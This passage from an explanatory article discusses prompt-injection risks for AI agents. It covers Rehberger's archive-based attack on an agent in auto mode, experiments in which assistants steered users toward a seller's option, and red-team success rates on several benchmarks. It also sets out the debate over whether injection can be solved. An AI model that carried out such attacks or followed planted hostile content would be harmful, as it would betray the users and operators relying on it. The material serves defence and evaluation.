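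In August 2026 Rehberger reported an attack on auto mode with Opus 5 that worked 80% of the time. The agent downloaded an archive and ran a harmless-looking program that loaded a hostile file from the archive. In some runs the agent noticed the hostile program and tried to stop it, but auto mode blocked the command. Willison agreed with a reader that this was not a classic prompt injection, because the model never obeyed a planted instruction. An approval system still has to deal with such attacks.

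People can also understand every word on the screen and still approve what the attacker wants. In the experiments by Wang and colleagues described earlier, users explicitly authorised the seller's option more often in all 18 combinations of test environment and simulated user. The most effective part of the attack was an accurate link between the user's private needs and a real feature of the product. A confirmation dialog would have recorded valid consent, because the manipulation happened earlier, in the advice.

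Approval works best for rare actions whose details a person can check against another source. For example, the shop's assistant could show the order record beside a proposed refund, with the amount and destination account in full. Fixed limits are better for frequent, harmless actions such as looking up a delivery, because staff will learn to click through repeated approval requests.

### Can the weakness be removed?

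Developers who expect training to solve the problem have better evidence than they did a year ago. On one version of Gray Swan's benchmark, the attack success rate after 15 attempts fell from 6.5% for Claude Fable 5 to 1.0% for Fable 5.1. On an earlier version, it fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5. Google's models have improved too, and thezvi, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, called that model's resistance "world class". Trajectory Labs, a testing firm that Anthropic commissioned, made 720 attempts in 72 scenarios against three Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. Anthropic's Cat Wu said the company had "pretty much mitigated every attack".

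Outsiders have had similar results. Fernando Irarrázaval invited the public to email an assistant running on Claude Opus 4.6 and try to make it reveal a secret. About 2,000 people made 6,000 attempts, and every attempt failed.

If all 720 attempts had been independent, zero successes would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.4%, at 95% confidence. For 6,000 attempts, the limit is about 0.05%. Both limits apply only to attacks like the ones tested, and Rehberger's attack took a route that the 720 attempts had evidently not covered.

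The UK's National Cyber Security Centre took the opposing view in December 2025, arguing that prompt injection may never be fully preventable in the way that SQL injection is, because a language model does not keep commands and data apart. It calls models inherently confusable deputies and advises designers to reduce the likelihood and impact of an attack instead of waiting for a complete fix. CaMeL does not contradict this, because it separates commands from data in the software around the models, and the model that reads the mail is still as easy to fool as before.

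Progress has also been uneven. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, concludes that Mythos 5 and its safeguards were less effective against injection than earlier models and their safeguards. More capable models are not always more resistant. With no safeguards in place, the stronger coding attacker had a success rate of 19.5% against the smaller Claude Sonnet 5 and 90.9% against Opus 5.

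The two camps disagree less than their headlines suggest. OpenAI also said in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, and Google justifies its fixed rules for outgoing links by saying that no detector catches every attempt. They still disagree about how much an assistant should be allowed to do at today's failure rates. Willison accepts that training has made attacks much harder, but still advises against any system in which a successful attack could cause irreversible damage. By that standard, the shop's assistant can look up deliveries and draft replies based on strangers' emails, but it should not send refunds unless a person checks them first.
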